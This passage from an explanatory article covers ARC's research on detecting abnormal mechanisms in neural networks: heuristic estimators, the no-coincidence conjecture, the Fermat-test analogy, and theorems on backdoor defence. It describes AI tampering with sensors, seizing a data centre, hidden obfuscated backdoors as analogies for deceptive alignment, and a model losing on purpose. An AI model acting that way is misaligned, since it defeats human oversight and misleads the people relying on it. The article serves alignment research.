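| When *D* is 1, they are both 1 only if *b* is 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 16/64 | 16/64 (25%) |

The last line is exact, and corresponds to a covariance of 7/64 between *L* and *R*. We can check it by going through the eight possible inputs. The output is 1 for only two of them, when only *a* is 1 and when only *c* is 1.

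In the third line, a correct observation makes the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues do not think any estimator can avoid this, and they accept that someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed. Having two opponents pick arguments for opposite conclusions doesn't always help. These problems complicate ARC's hope that people would not have to trust whatever finds an explanation. The researchers thought the severe cases involved only badly behaved quantities, such as certain infinite sums. They wrote that their goal would be impossible if similar problems turned up for arbitrary quantities.

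### Cumulant propagation

A neural network has too many steps for anyone to work through like this. The simplest way to automate the process is to go through the steps in order and estimate the average of each, as if they were unrelated. A better way is to also estimate the covariance of every pair of steps, but a circuit with a million steps has about 500 billion pairs. An argument can then be just a list of the pairs worth tracking, and the program treats every other covariance as zero.

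Pairs are not always enough. Suppose that *X* and *Y* are each +1 or −1 at random, and *Z* is their product. No two of the three are related, so a program that tracks only pairs estimates that *XYZ* averages 0. In fact it is always 1. To capture such cases, Christiano and colleagues use *joint cumulants*, which measure the part of a relationship that involves a whole group of quantities and that smaller groups do not account for. For one quantity the cumulant is the average, and for two it is the covariance. For three it is

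κ(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = E[*XYZ*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*]E[*Z*] − Cov(*X*, *Y*)E[*Z*] − Cov(*X*, *Z*)E[*Y*] − Cov(*Y*, *Z*)E[*X*]

which equals 1 in this example. Their method, *cumulant propagation*, calculates the cumulants of each step from those of earlier steps. The argument lists which groups to track, and the program sets every other cumulant to zero. This generalises the presumption of independence, because by default it assumes that a group has no relationship beyond those of its smaller parts.

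The method has all the properties on their list except respect for proofs, and it can give impossible answers. Suppose that *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have average 0 and variance 1, that *X* and *Y* have covariance 0.9, and that *Y* and *Z* do too. Nobody has told the program to track *X* and *Z*. The average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² is

6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × Cov(*X*, *Z*) = −1.2 + 2 × Cov(*X*, *Z*)

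With the missing covariance set to zero, the estimate is −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Raising every negative estimate to zero would discard what the program had learned, and estimates of sums might no longer equal the sums of the estimates. In this case it is better to estimate the missing covariance from the known ones. If *X* and *Z* are both closely related to *Y*, they are probably related to each other, and a natural guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That guess raises the estimate to 0.42.

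For larger groups, the researchers knew of no fix that avoided an exponential increase in running time. In 2022 they made finding a better algorithm their priority for this part of the work. They wrote that if none exists, some of their optimism about such estimates would be in doubt.

Later papers refined the requirements. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studied estimates for sums and respect for proofs in logic circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

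### Does every striking fact have a reason?

Even a perfect estimator would be of little use to ARC if some models' behaviour had no explanation for the estimator to use. ARC's belief that explanations exist comes from a general view about mathematics, the "no-coincidence principle" proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Under this principle, any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, we would expect someone to find out why.

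The reason can be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians now have a convincing heuristic argument for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproven. Christiano and colleagues think that most well-studied patterns in mathematics have an adequate explanation of this kind, even in areas full of unproven conjectures.

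Such a general principle is hard to confirm or refute. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version for one kind of circuit, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The circuits are *reversible*, meaning that every gate is one-to-one, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit *C* maps 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits, and it has the property *P*(*C*) if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

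The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is an algorithm *V*, the verifier, which runs in polynomial time and takes a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every *C* with property *P*, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Neyman suggests making a random circuit from *n*² layers of *n* gates. Each gate takes three randomly assigned wires and applies a function chosen at random from the 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits.

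Take *n* = 3, so that the circuit has nine bits. There are 2⁶ = 64 inputs that end in three zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random function, each of the corresponding outputs has a 1 in 8 chance of ending in three zeros. The chance that none of them does is

(7/8)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. This treats the outputs as independent. In a reversible circuit they must all be different, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 9,500. In general the chance is roughly *e* to the power −2ⁿ, so at *n* = 10 it is already smaller than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

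Some circuits do have the property. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. Neyman thinks that when *n* is large, a circuit with the property must have some such structure, because the property is so unlikely to arise by chance. A rough count supports him. For circuits of the depth he suggests, once *n* reaches about 16, we would not expect even one of all the possible circuits to have the property by chance.

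### Why the verifier may make mistakes

The conjecture needs the 99% because if the verifier had to reject *every* circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which Neyman and his colleagues, like most complexity theorists, believe is false. NP = coNP would imply that whenever a puzzle of a certain very general kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

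The weaker requirement lets the verifier accept a circuit for a reason that only makes the property plausible. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the remaining 2*n*. It has the property with probability about 1/*e*, or 37%. The verifier can't determine which of these circuits have the property, but it can accept them all if the advice identifies the unchanged bits, because very few random circuits leave those bits unchanged.

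ARC tried several versions before this one. In the original, the surprising property was that a circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could test for this without any advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. The property is also unsurprising, because many random circuits give the same output for every input. ARC also considered networks of points and lines containing surprisingly many triangles, but that version was true for a fairly uninteresting reason.

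### What the conjecture would give ELK

ARC sees a trained network as similar to a circuit with property *P*. The network predicts its training data far better than a random network would, and ARC wants to know what about its structure makes this possible. The conjecture, if true, gives some reason to believe that such behaviour always has an explanation short enough to write down and check. *A computational no coincidence principle*, a forum copy of Neyman's post, adds that ARC's belief in its overall agenda depends at least partly on the conjecture. If the conjecture were false, ARC might give up on explaining neural networks and change direction. That would undermine one route to a worst-case solution.

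Even if the conjecture is true, it does not provide a way to find the advice. A cryptographer could take a circuit that obviously has the property and scramble it so thoroughly that nobody can see why the result has the property. A short explanation would still exist, consisting of the original circuit and a record of how the cryptographer scrambled it, but there might be no feasible way to recover it.

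The length of the explanation is also a problem, because ARC wants honest models to need only slightly more resources than ordinary ones. A polynomial limit on length still allows an explanation as long as the tenth power of the circuit's size. Neyman thinks the explanation can probably be much shorter, growing only slightly faster than the circuit, but this is a separate, stronger claim.

Neyman acknowledges that a verifier might satisfy the conjecture using advice that isn't an explanation in the ordinary sense, because it can't naturally be read as describing the circuit's structure. For anomaly detection, the advice would also have to divide into parts that one can keep or leave out, which the conjecture does not require.

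One reader asked whether an explanation of a language model could just be a compressed table of its training data. ARC replied that an explanation would include facts the model had learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". The explanation of a large model might therefore be about as large as the model. An explanation of that size would satisfy the conjecture, but most people wouldn't call it understanding.

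### Behaviour with no short explanation

Several readers doubted the principle itself. One cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, which holds that running a simple system is often the quickest way to find out what it does. On this view, most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than "we checked it and its true". For example, a program might stop after exactly 100 steps, with no explanation beyond the steps themselves.

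Jacob Hilton, replying for ARC, agreed that many coincidences have no reason and explained which ones the principle covers. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that ought to occur 1% of the time. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such possibilities, so we should expect about ten of them to occur by luck. The principle covers a coincidence only if it is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect even one by luck among all the possibilities that take that many bits to specify. ARC chose the property *P* to be this unlikely.

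The reader answered that luck is not the only problem. Every formal system has true statements that it can't prove, or can prove only at enormous length, and he expected the same of any system of heuristic arguments. He thought mathematicians usually find reasons because they choose to study well-behaved objects.

Christiano and colleagues had considered both points in 2022. They argued that mathematicians would be fascinated by a pattern nobody could explain, so we would expect to have heard of more examples if they were common. They also knew of no self-referential paradox that would prevent an estimator from giving every true statement some chance of being true. However, they weren't sure whether a heuristic argument could always support the claim that a strong set of axioms is free of contradictions.

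That reply concerns whether an explanation exists at all. A finite circuit always has one, because one can list every input and check it. Christiano and colleagues consider such a list a very bad explanation, because it replaces one surprising fact with a huge number of steps that all happen to work out. For ELK, the important question is whether a much shorter explanation always exists.

Hilton's argument gives good reason to think that large circuits rarely or never have the property by luck, but a circuit could also have it because of a structure too intricate for any short string to describe. Most complexity theorists believe that some circuits with the property have no short *proof* of this. The conjecture requires each of these circuits to contain some simpler sign that it is not random. That seems to me a reasonable hope, but Hilton's argument gives it little support.

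Neyman's direct evidence was that ARC had looked at small reversible circuits chosen at random from those with the property, and the reason each one had it was obvious. But small circuits have little room for intricate structure, and Neyman accepted that larger ones might be different. For those he relied on the same intuition as before. In another forum reply, ARC said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

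### Work on the conjecture since 2025

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a forum post from March 2025, showed that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions, given one extra assumption. If that assumption holds, the exact 99% figure matters less than it seems.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) is the most substantial follow-up, and it brings the conjecture closer to neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson ask when an untrained network with random weights behaves like a random function. Without such a baseline, we can't say which behaviours would be surprising. The answer depends on the *activation function*, the simple curve that each neuron applies to its input.

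They follow two different inputs through a very wide network and calculate how strongly the resulting signals are correlated at each layer. If the signals are uncorrelated at one layer, their correlation at the next is

(average of the activation function)² / (average of its square)

where both averages are over the standard bell curve. For ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, this is 1/π, or about 0.32. The correlation then keeps growing towards 1, so a deep ReLU network gives nearly the same output for different inputs. For *tanh*, an S-shaped curve that averages zero, uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated, and other correlations shrink towards zero unless the two inputs are multiples of each other. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU makes its average zero too, with the same effect. Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that, with suitable settings, outputs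 become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero.

They then propose a version of the conjecture for *tanh* networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. As written, this property does not seem to be rare. If the outputs are independent, each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being all negative, so about 1/*e*, or 37%, of networks would have the property. The verifier would have to accept all of these networks while rejecting 99% of networks, which is impossible. One possible repair is to look at only half of the output numbers. All-negative results would then be much more common, and a network would be extremely unlikely to have none.

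Even a repaired version would have weaker foundations than ARC's. Other researchers have proved that the outputs of random reversible circuits are exponentially close to independent. For networks, Dunbar and Aaronson prove only that the dependence is polynomially small, and they think a stronger result may require exponentially wide networks. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. The conjecture also concerns untrained networks, and would need a further argument to apply to the trained networks that ELK is about.

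No proof or refutation of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) conjecture was known as of October 2026. ARC does not expect a proof. It thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could completely rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. A refutation also looks difficult. One reader pointed out that a proof that a whole family of circuits had the property could serve as the short advice for each of them, so nobody could ever exhibit a proven counterexample. Neyman replied that a refutation could instead show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying it.

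ARC could still find a verifier that probably works, and Neyman considers this realistic. But when he published the conjecture, ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. Later in 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* stated the belief behind its research differently, in terms of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can.

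## Whether explanations can be found and mechanisms told apart

An explanation can exist but be too hard to find, as with the circuit that a cryptographer has scrambled. Christiano published two posts about this risk in December 2022, a month after he set out the plan for detecting abnormal reasons. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* he wrote that he had some intuition for why ARC could define explanations and check whether they apply to a new case, and that he expected significant progress on both within six months. He had no simple story for why ARC could find the explanations, and considered this the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* took up a deeper worry, that there might be no efficient program that could tell a real diamond from a faked picture of one.

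### Searching for explanations during training

Suppose a predictor often forecasts that a smiling face will appear on camera. ARC needs an explanation that covers the cases where it predicts that a person will be there, but not the cases where it predicts that someone will feed the camera a picture. Christiano gave a deliberately simple example, in which one neuron represents a person being in front of the camera. Researchers could check that faces appear when the neuron fires, and that it fires when we would expect a person to be present. The hard part would be finding the neuron, and he thought finding the real representation would also be the hard part, however complicated it was.

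This goal is more modest than most interpretability research in that nobody has to understand the explanation. But the explanation has to satisfy a formal definition, which ARC did not yet have, and that requirement may also make the goal more ambitious.

Given a definition of an explanation and a program that checks proposals against it, finding an explanation becomes a well-posed search problem. Christiano's first hope was that an explanation never needs more parameters than the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of why it uses "happy" and "smile" together would need at most that many. A random search would then find the explanation at least as fast as it finds the model. If the search instead improves the model through small random changes, the argument also requires each matching change to the explanation to be no larger than the change to the model. Gradient descent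 is harder to analyse, but he thought it very plausible that the argument would apply there too.

The Game of Life shows that this hope is too simple. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity on the grid may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. For such cases, Christiano argued instead that a *glider*, a small pattern that travels diagonally, can cause a noticeable regularity only if gliders often arise by chance. A given glider with an empty border fills a five-by-five square, so if each cell starts alive or dead at random, it appears in about one in 34 million squares. A simulation with billions of cells will contain many gliders from the start, and anyone who examines billions of random squares will find one too. If a simulation is too small for gliders to appear, explaining its regularities doesn't require finding them.

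He therefore thought it plausible that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, though his main evidence was that ARC had found no clear counterexample. The glider argument depends on the structure arising from random noise, because how often it appears then limits how long the search takes. A structure that training built over millions of steps need not appear in noise at any such rate. In those cases, ARC would need to develop the explanation alongside the model rather than work backwards from a finished network.

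### Primes and their impostors

Christiano decided to first study a simpler question: whether a program can tell which of two mechanisms produced the result in a given case. Such a program is called a *discriminator*. An honest reporter needs at least this ability because it must distinguish plans that protect the diamond from plans that fake its picture. ARC's "plan A" was that an efficient discriminator exists for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms.

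The best candidate he had for a hard case was the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*.
2. Calculate *a*ⁿ and find the remainder when it is divided by *n*. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when *n* is enormous.
3. If the remainder is *a*, the number passes.

Every prime passes. For example, dividing 2⁷ = 128 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Most other numbers fail. With *a* = 2, 15 fails because dividing 2¹⁵ = 32,768 by 15 leaves 8. 15 does pass with *a* = 4, but trying a second value of *a* usually catches such numbers. The exceptions are the *Carmichael numbers*, which are not prime but pass with every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

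A number with no repeated prime factor passes with every *a* exactly when *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it because 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. Primes and 561 therefore pass through two clearly different mechanisms.

Suppose people know only the Fermat test and think of a "prime" as whatever makes numbers pass it. They ask an AI for a number that passes and has some other property. If that property is rare among primes, they may well get a Carmichael number. In an extreme case, they might ask for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3. No prime qualifies, but the Carmichael number 561 does. In the vault, a number that passes corresponds to a plan after which the camera shows a diamond, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. If the owner needs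 a plan that works against a very capable robber, tampering may be much easier to find than protection.

One reader objected that an AI can't tamper with the sensors by a method it doesn't know about. Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to know the method. It can test numbers until one passes a primality test, without representing the difference between primes and Carmichael numbers. In the same way, it can consider plans until it predicts that one's result will look good.

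Primality is not a counterexample to plan A, because better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test also checks the intermediate steps. With *a* = 2 and *n* = 561, the remainders of 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ are 263, 166, 67 and 1. Each remainder after the first is the square of the previous one modulo 561, so 67 squared leaves a remainder of 1. If *n* were prime, only the remainders 1 and *n* − 1 could have a square that leaves 1, so 561 is not prime.

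Christiano worried that training might find the Fermat test without finding a better one. Mathematicians had no better test until the 1970s. The stronger tests are more complex, and he saw no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. He hoped someone could describe a stronger test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and adding "randomize these parts". This seemed most promising for a test that adds an unknown *X* to the calculation. But an automatic method would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which he called a tall order.

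In a reply to the post (*All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*), Benton distinguished the claim that an efficient discriminator exists from the claim that an efficient procedure can take any model and produce its discriminator. Anomaly detection needs the procedure. We have discriminators for primes, but we know of no procedure that would have produced them from the Fermat test. Benton suspected that some mechanisms have no efficient discriminator, but was inclined to think that sensor tampering has one, perhaps because it has features that the general case lacks.

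Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms without a known discriminator. This did not reassure him much, because a claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, physics and neural networks, and he had never seen one like it. Counterexamples were also hard to look for without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". Other examples weakened the intuition that a hidden structure must leave a readable trace. For instance, a calculation called a determinant can show that the points of a network can be paired up without showing how to pair them. He guessed there was a 20% chance that some formal version of plan A was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

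### If no discriminator exists

Christiano's fallback argument, in full, is that if ARC's method fails because no efficient algorithm can distinguish tampering from success, rival methods have the same problem. In that case, even if ARC had a correct label for every plan, including those no human could judge, gradient descent could not learn an honest reporter, because no network of practical size would compute the right answers.

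He applied it to several approaches. The penalties ARC tried in 2021 favour an honest reporter, but training can't find one if none exists. Interpretability fails however well researchers understand the model, because that understanding would still have to give them an efficient way to recognise tampering. If the best way to plan is to use an opaque predictor, debate and amplification must either use one too, and have the same problem, or produce weaker systems.

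The argument does not fully defend ARC's approach, because it shows that every method fails without a *discriminator*, while ARC's method needs an *explanation*, which could be harder to find. Christiano's intuition was that a proof that discriminators can be found would, more likely than not, suggest a similar proof for explanations. If he was wrong, there may be models for which nobody can find an explanation, even though gradient descent could learn an honest reporter from them if given correct labels. ARC's method would fail on those models, but another method might succeed.

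The argument also doesn't rescue a worst-case solution. If some predictor makes tampering and success look the same and there is no discriminator to tell them apart, no reporter attached to it will be reliable. ARC could say that this is not a counterexample, because its rules require the model to know that its answer is wrong, and in a sense the model here doesn't know. Christiano considered this option but did not want to rely on it while "knowledge" was so vague. The AI could still choose plans that competently disempower humanity, so excluding such cases would make ELK more likely to be solvable but would also make a solution less useful.

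He therefore looked for additional assumptions that might help even if plan A is false:

- **Tampering is harder than the task.** People could install many sensors and reject any plan whose recordings contain the slightest sign of interference. But if a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up stored in a data centre, an AI that seizes the data centre can write what it likes. Christiano was also uneasy about a world in which the most capable systems "want" to tamper and only the balance of physical power stops them.
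- **Tampering requires trying.** Sensors might be robust enough that random actions would practically never fool them. Whatever proposes the plans would then have to aim at tampering, and might have to represent the difference even if the predictor does not. Christiano could not easily turn the prime-number example into a counterexample to this, which suggested that it was a separate question.
- **The AI understands what it is doing.** Being prime is close to a raw fact, without much internal structure. A person standing in front of a camera has plenty of structure, and a model that predicts both the person and the tampering may need to understand them in a way that rules out the bad case. Researchers would have to define this kind of understanding and check that the model has it.

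Christiano concluded that if distinct mechanisms can be indistinguishable, any approach that keeps working as AI becomes more capable will need assumptions like these. So even by his account, it is too strong to say that every approach fails. He also thought that people might manage for a long time without a worst-case solution, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems. That is a reason to hope that something less will be enough, but not that distinct mechanisms alone will provide a worst-case solution.

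### A game about hidden triggers

In 2024 ARC proved theorems about a more precise version of the problem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a game between an attacker, who hides a backdoor in a function, and a defender, who has to notice when an input triggers it:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* that answers 0 or 1 to each string of *n* bits.
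2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\*. It must give the opposite answer to *f* at the trigger, and may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can examine the full description of the function and run it on other inputs.

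Both functions must belong to an agreed class, such as circuits up to a certain size. The defender can win half the time by guessing, so the question is which classes allow a defender to win nearly always.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could see it before choosing *f*, they could pick an *f* that makes an exception only at the trigger, and an *f*\* that makes an exception only somewhere else. Given either function, the defender would see one with a single exception and an input that is not the exception, and could only guess whether it was *f* or *f*\*.

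If computing time is unlimited, whether the defender can reliably win depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions. This standard measure of the class's flexibility is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest probability of losing that the defender can achieve is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to one-half, the probability of losing by guessing. The defender can therefore win nearly always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

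To learn a cleaner copy of the suspicious function, the defender runs it on a small random sample of inputs and trains a new function on the answers. A small sample will usually miss every input on which *f*\* differs from *f*, so the copy will usually lack the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if most copies disagree with the suspicious function on the input in question. By the estimates in the proof, the defender loses at most about 15 × *d* × ε of the time, where *d* is the VC dimension. If ε is one in 100,000, that is 0.15% when *d* = 10 and 15% when *d* = 1,000.

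This method takes exponential time in general. But if an algorithm can learn the class in polynomial time from random examples, the defender can use it to detect backdoors in polynomial time. The reverse doesn't hold. In a model where programs can consult a shared random function, there is a class that is easy to defend but not to learn.

### When detection is computationally infeasible

The negative result concerns circuits of polynomial size. If *one-way functions* (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Indistinguishability obfuscation is the kind of scrambling that ARC had used in its replies to contest entries, and cryptographers constructed it in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

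The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and publishes a scrambled version as *f*. When the trigger arrives, the attacker modifies the key so that it still works on every other input but reveals nothing about the right answer at the trigger. The attacker then builds in the wrong answer at the trigger and scrambles the resulting function to get *f*\*.

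The defender can't distinguish *f* from *f*\* because neither can be distinguished from an intermediate version that has the modified key and the *right* answer built in. This version behaves exactly like *f*, so the scrambling hides the difference between them. It differs from *f*\* only in its answer at the trigger, and without the original key, nobody can efficiently determine which answer is right.

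In this construction *f*\* differs from *f* on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with *n* while ε shrinks exponentially. The description of the function and the examples contain enough information to identify the trigger, but doing so would take too long.

For simpler functions, a defender can succeed by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A *decision tree* checks one input bit at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that if inputs are uniformly random and the tree isn't too large, the defender only needs to look at the leaf's depth, which is the number of bits checked on the way to it. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and never checks the same bit twice along a path. A random input reaches a leaf at depth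 20 or more less than 0.1% of the time, since only about one input in a million reaches any particular leaf that deep. If *f*\* may differ from *f* on at most one in 2⁴⁰ inputs, the trigger must reach a leaf at depth 20 or more in at least one of the two trees. The trigger is chosen at random, so it very rarely reaches such a leaf in *f* and must therefore nearly always reach one in *f*\*. The defender can raise the alarm whenever the leaf is that deep, without learning anything or running the tree on other inputs.

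ARC calls this a *mechanistic* defence, and had few other examples. For logical formulas, a natural defence is to look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read, who helped with the work, found a formula that defeats it. The backdoored version differs from the original on only one input, the trigger, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is active on the trigger and on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, or about one in 500 million when *n* = 30. A defender may therefore have to rewrite a mechanism in the right form before anything about it looks unusual.

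### What the theorems say about mechanisms

Under the cryptographic assumptions, the result on circuits rules out any efficient general method for determining, from a finished circuit and random examples of its behaviour, whether a given input activates an abnormal mechanism. This applies whether the method uses activations, heuristic explanations or anything else.

The cryptographic construction above doesn't rule out a worst-case training strategy, because ARC would see how the model was trained. A defender who had the original key could calculate the right answer at the trigger and notice the difference. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process and data might similarly make up for any scrambling in a trained network. They think training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction, but much more likely to produce a model that is obscure in a less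 formal sense.

The positive results don't transfer neatly to ELK either. The researchers intended backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. But the defences depend on the attacker's strategy having to work for a *random* trigger, and nothing holds a deceptive AI to that restriction. Learning a clean copy is also an odd remedy if ordinary learning produced the deception. The researchers expected mechanistic defences to transfer better. Another difference is that a backdoor changes the function's answer, while tampering with the vault leaves the forecast looking the same and changes only the reason for it.

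These theorems are also relevant to the gap in Christiano's fallback argument. At least in the game, telling mechanisms apart can be easier than explaining them, because a defender who learns clean copies detects the backdoor without explaining anything.

### Which facts need explaining?

Matolcsi worked on ARC's theoretical research from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt the agenda. His series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), describes the difficulties he remembered the team discussing. He warned that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the plan, so ARC might have answers he had missed.

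He worried most about what he called *empirical regularities*. If we type "Barack" into GPT-2, it continues with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American history rather than the network, so an explanation of the network has to take this fact as given. But if the explanation may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever we ask it to, we will learn nothing from it about deception. ARC needed to separate these cases, and Matolcsi noticed that the team often postponed its hardest questions until it had solved this problem.

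An ARC researcher replied that a framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable even before it could detect anomalies. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that realistic alignment applications can't avoid the question, because the models involved will have learned from real-world data. In a comment on Matolcsi's post in 2026, someone who had returned to ARC gave a more definite answer, saying that ARC now wants to learn the simplest facts it can about the data and derive the model's behaviour from them. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to state, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that selects simple facts would not start from it.

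This answer gives a principle for drawing the line but not yet a method. Another participant had already objected to a similar argument that a preference for simplicity doesn't by itself get rid of scheming. The method still has to explain the deceptive reasoning reliably, even when doing so doesn't make the account simpler.

Matolcsi's second problem was how to allocate a limited budget for finding explanations. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. An explanation that connects the two facts would normally count as better. But if ARC rewards such connections, the search may use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches the parts of the model that matter for safety. ARC could try to reward explanations only of what the model itself understands, but Matolcsi was not sure this idea made sense.

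In 2025 ARC thought it might be able to start from a reliable but slow program for recognising catastrophes and trace which parts of the model affected the program's verdict. Matolcsi said there was no plan for the tracing. The 2026 comment describes a different approach, in which nobody has to choose what to explain. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation with about as many, learned during training, that helps to answer all typical questions about the network. The explanation would leave out unimportant details, and the program that uses it would spend more computing time on them when needed. The budget problem remains for facts about the outside world, where ARC wants to model roughly what the AI has learned.

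### Explanations that depend on other agents

An AI's success may also depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, the internet or human nature. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, an explanation should include as much about these things as the model knows. He could not see how to reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining why the AI really succeeds, rather than why it believes it will. The 2026 comment accepts that the explanation needs facts about the environment, for example that a calculator gives correct results, and proposes learning them by prediction, as models do.

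Explanations that refer to someone's goals raise a related difficulty. Matolcsi expects food on the shelves of a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there. He doesn't know the supply chain, and in a world full of agents, goals are often the only concise way to explain events. But "a very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. He never learned which explanations of this kind ARC would accept. The 2026 comment agrees that if an AI builds another AI, there is no guarantee that the new one is aligned. ARC would help the first AI align the new one in the same way it tries to help human researchers.

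Matolcsi also worried about when ARC would have to do the explaining. Language models spend most of their training learning to predict text, so ARC would have to build an explanation of that ability general enough to adapt later to any particular behaviour, which he found daunting. If a company wanted to keep using a base model it had trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask it to start training again.

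He also had doubts about whether explanations always exist. The *Hadamard conjecture* says that for every multiple of four, a square grid of that size can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC could find no simple argument for it. Because ARC generally believed that mathematical facts have reasons, it seemed committed to the view that either the conjecture has an undiscovered explanation or it is false.

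Christiano still separates the question of whether explanations exist from whether they can be found. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that networks have explanations in principle, but considers it much riskier to assume that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. The more recent plan makes the second assumption easier to test, because ARC can try to explain networks that work entirely inside a computer, where it can't blame a failure on unexplained facts about the world. The plan also requires more of the explanations, as the 2026 comment acknowledges.

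### Normal reasons in abnormal circumstances

Even with good explanations, Matolcsi doubted that ARC could distinguish tampering from a genuine but unprecedented defence, a problem ARC had recognised in 2022. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the vault's AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He found it hard to believe that any definition of a normal reason would accept this defence and still reject tampering. His colleagues expected false alarms only in such outlandish cases, but Matolcsi feared that an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough to cause one. He was unsure whether they really disagreed, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

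ARC also studied an easier case, in which people have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is then clearly defined as a case where the fast model gives an answer that the slow one would not. The method has to detect this without running the slow model. Matolcsi gave the example of a fast chess program and a slow search through every possible continuation. The two may often choose the same move, but he could not imagine how to match the program's activations to parts of the search, or how such a match would reveal that the program was losing on purpose.

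For the general case, ARC hoped to use the fact that tampering is fragile. If an AI locks the door against a robber and we imagine leaving out half its actions, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras will still agree. If the AI fakes the picture on two cameras and we leave out half its actions, one may show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. This is another way to use the relationship between sensors on which ARC's earlier repair depended. Matolcsi thought the idea clever but saw several problems:

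- **Too many combinations.** A plan with 50 actions has more than a quadrillion subsets. This worried him least, because a good search might not need to check them all.
- **Delegation.** If the AI hires people to fake both pictures, leaving out some of its own actions probably means that neither picture is faked. ARC hoped to remove parts of the *explanation* instead. But an honest plan also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he had no idea whether the cameras would still agree if one removed those.
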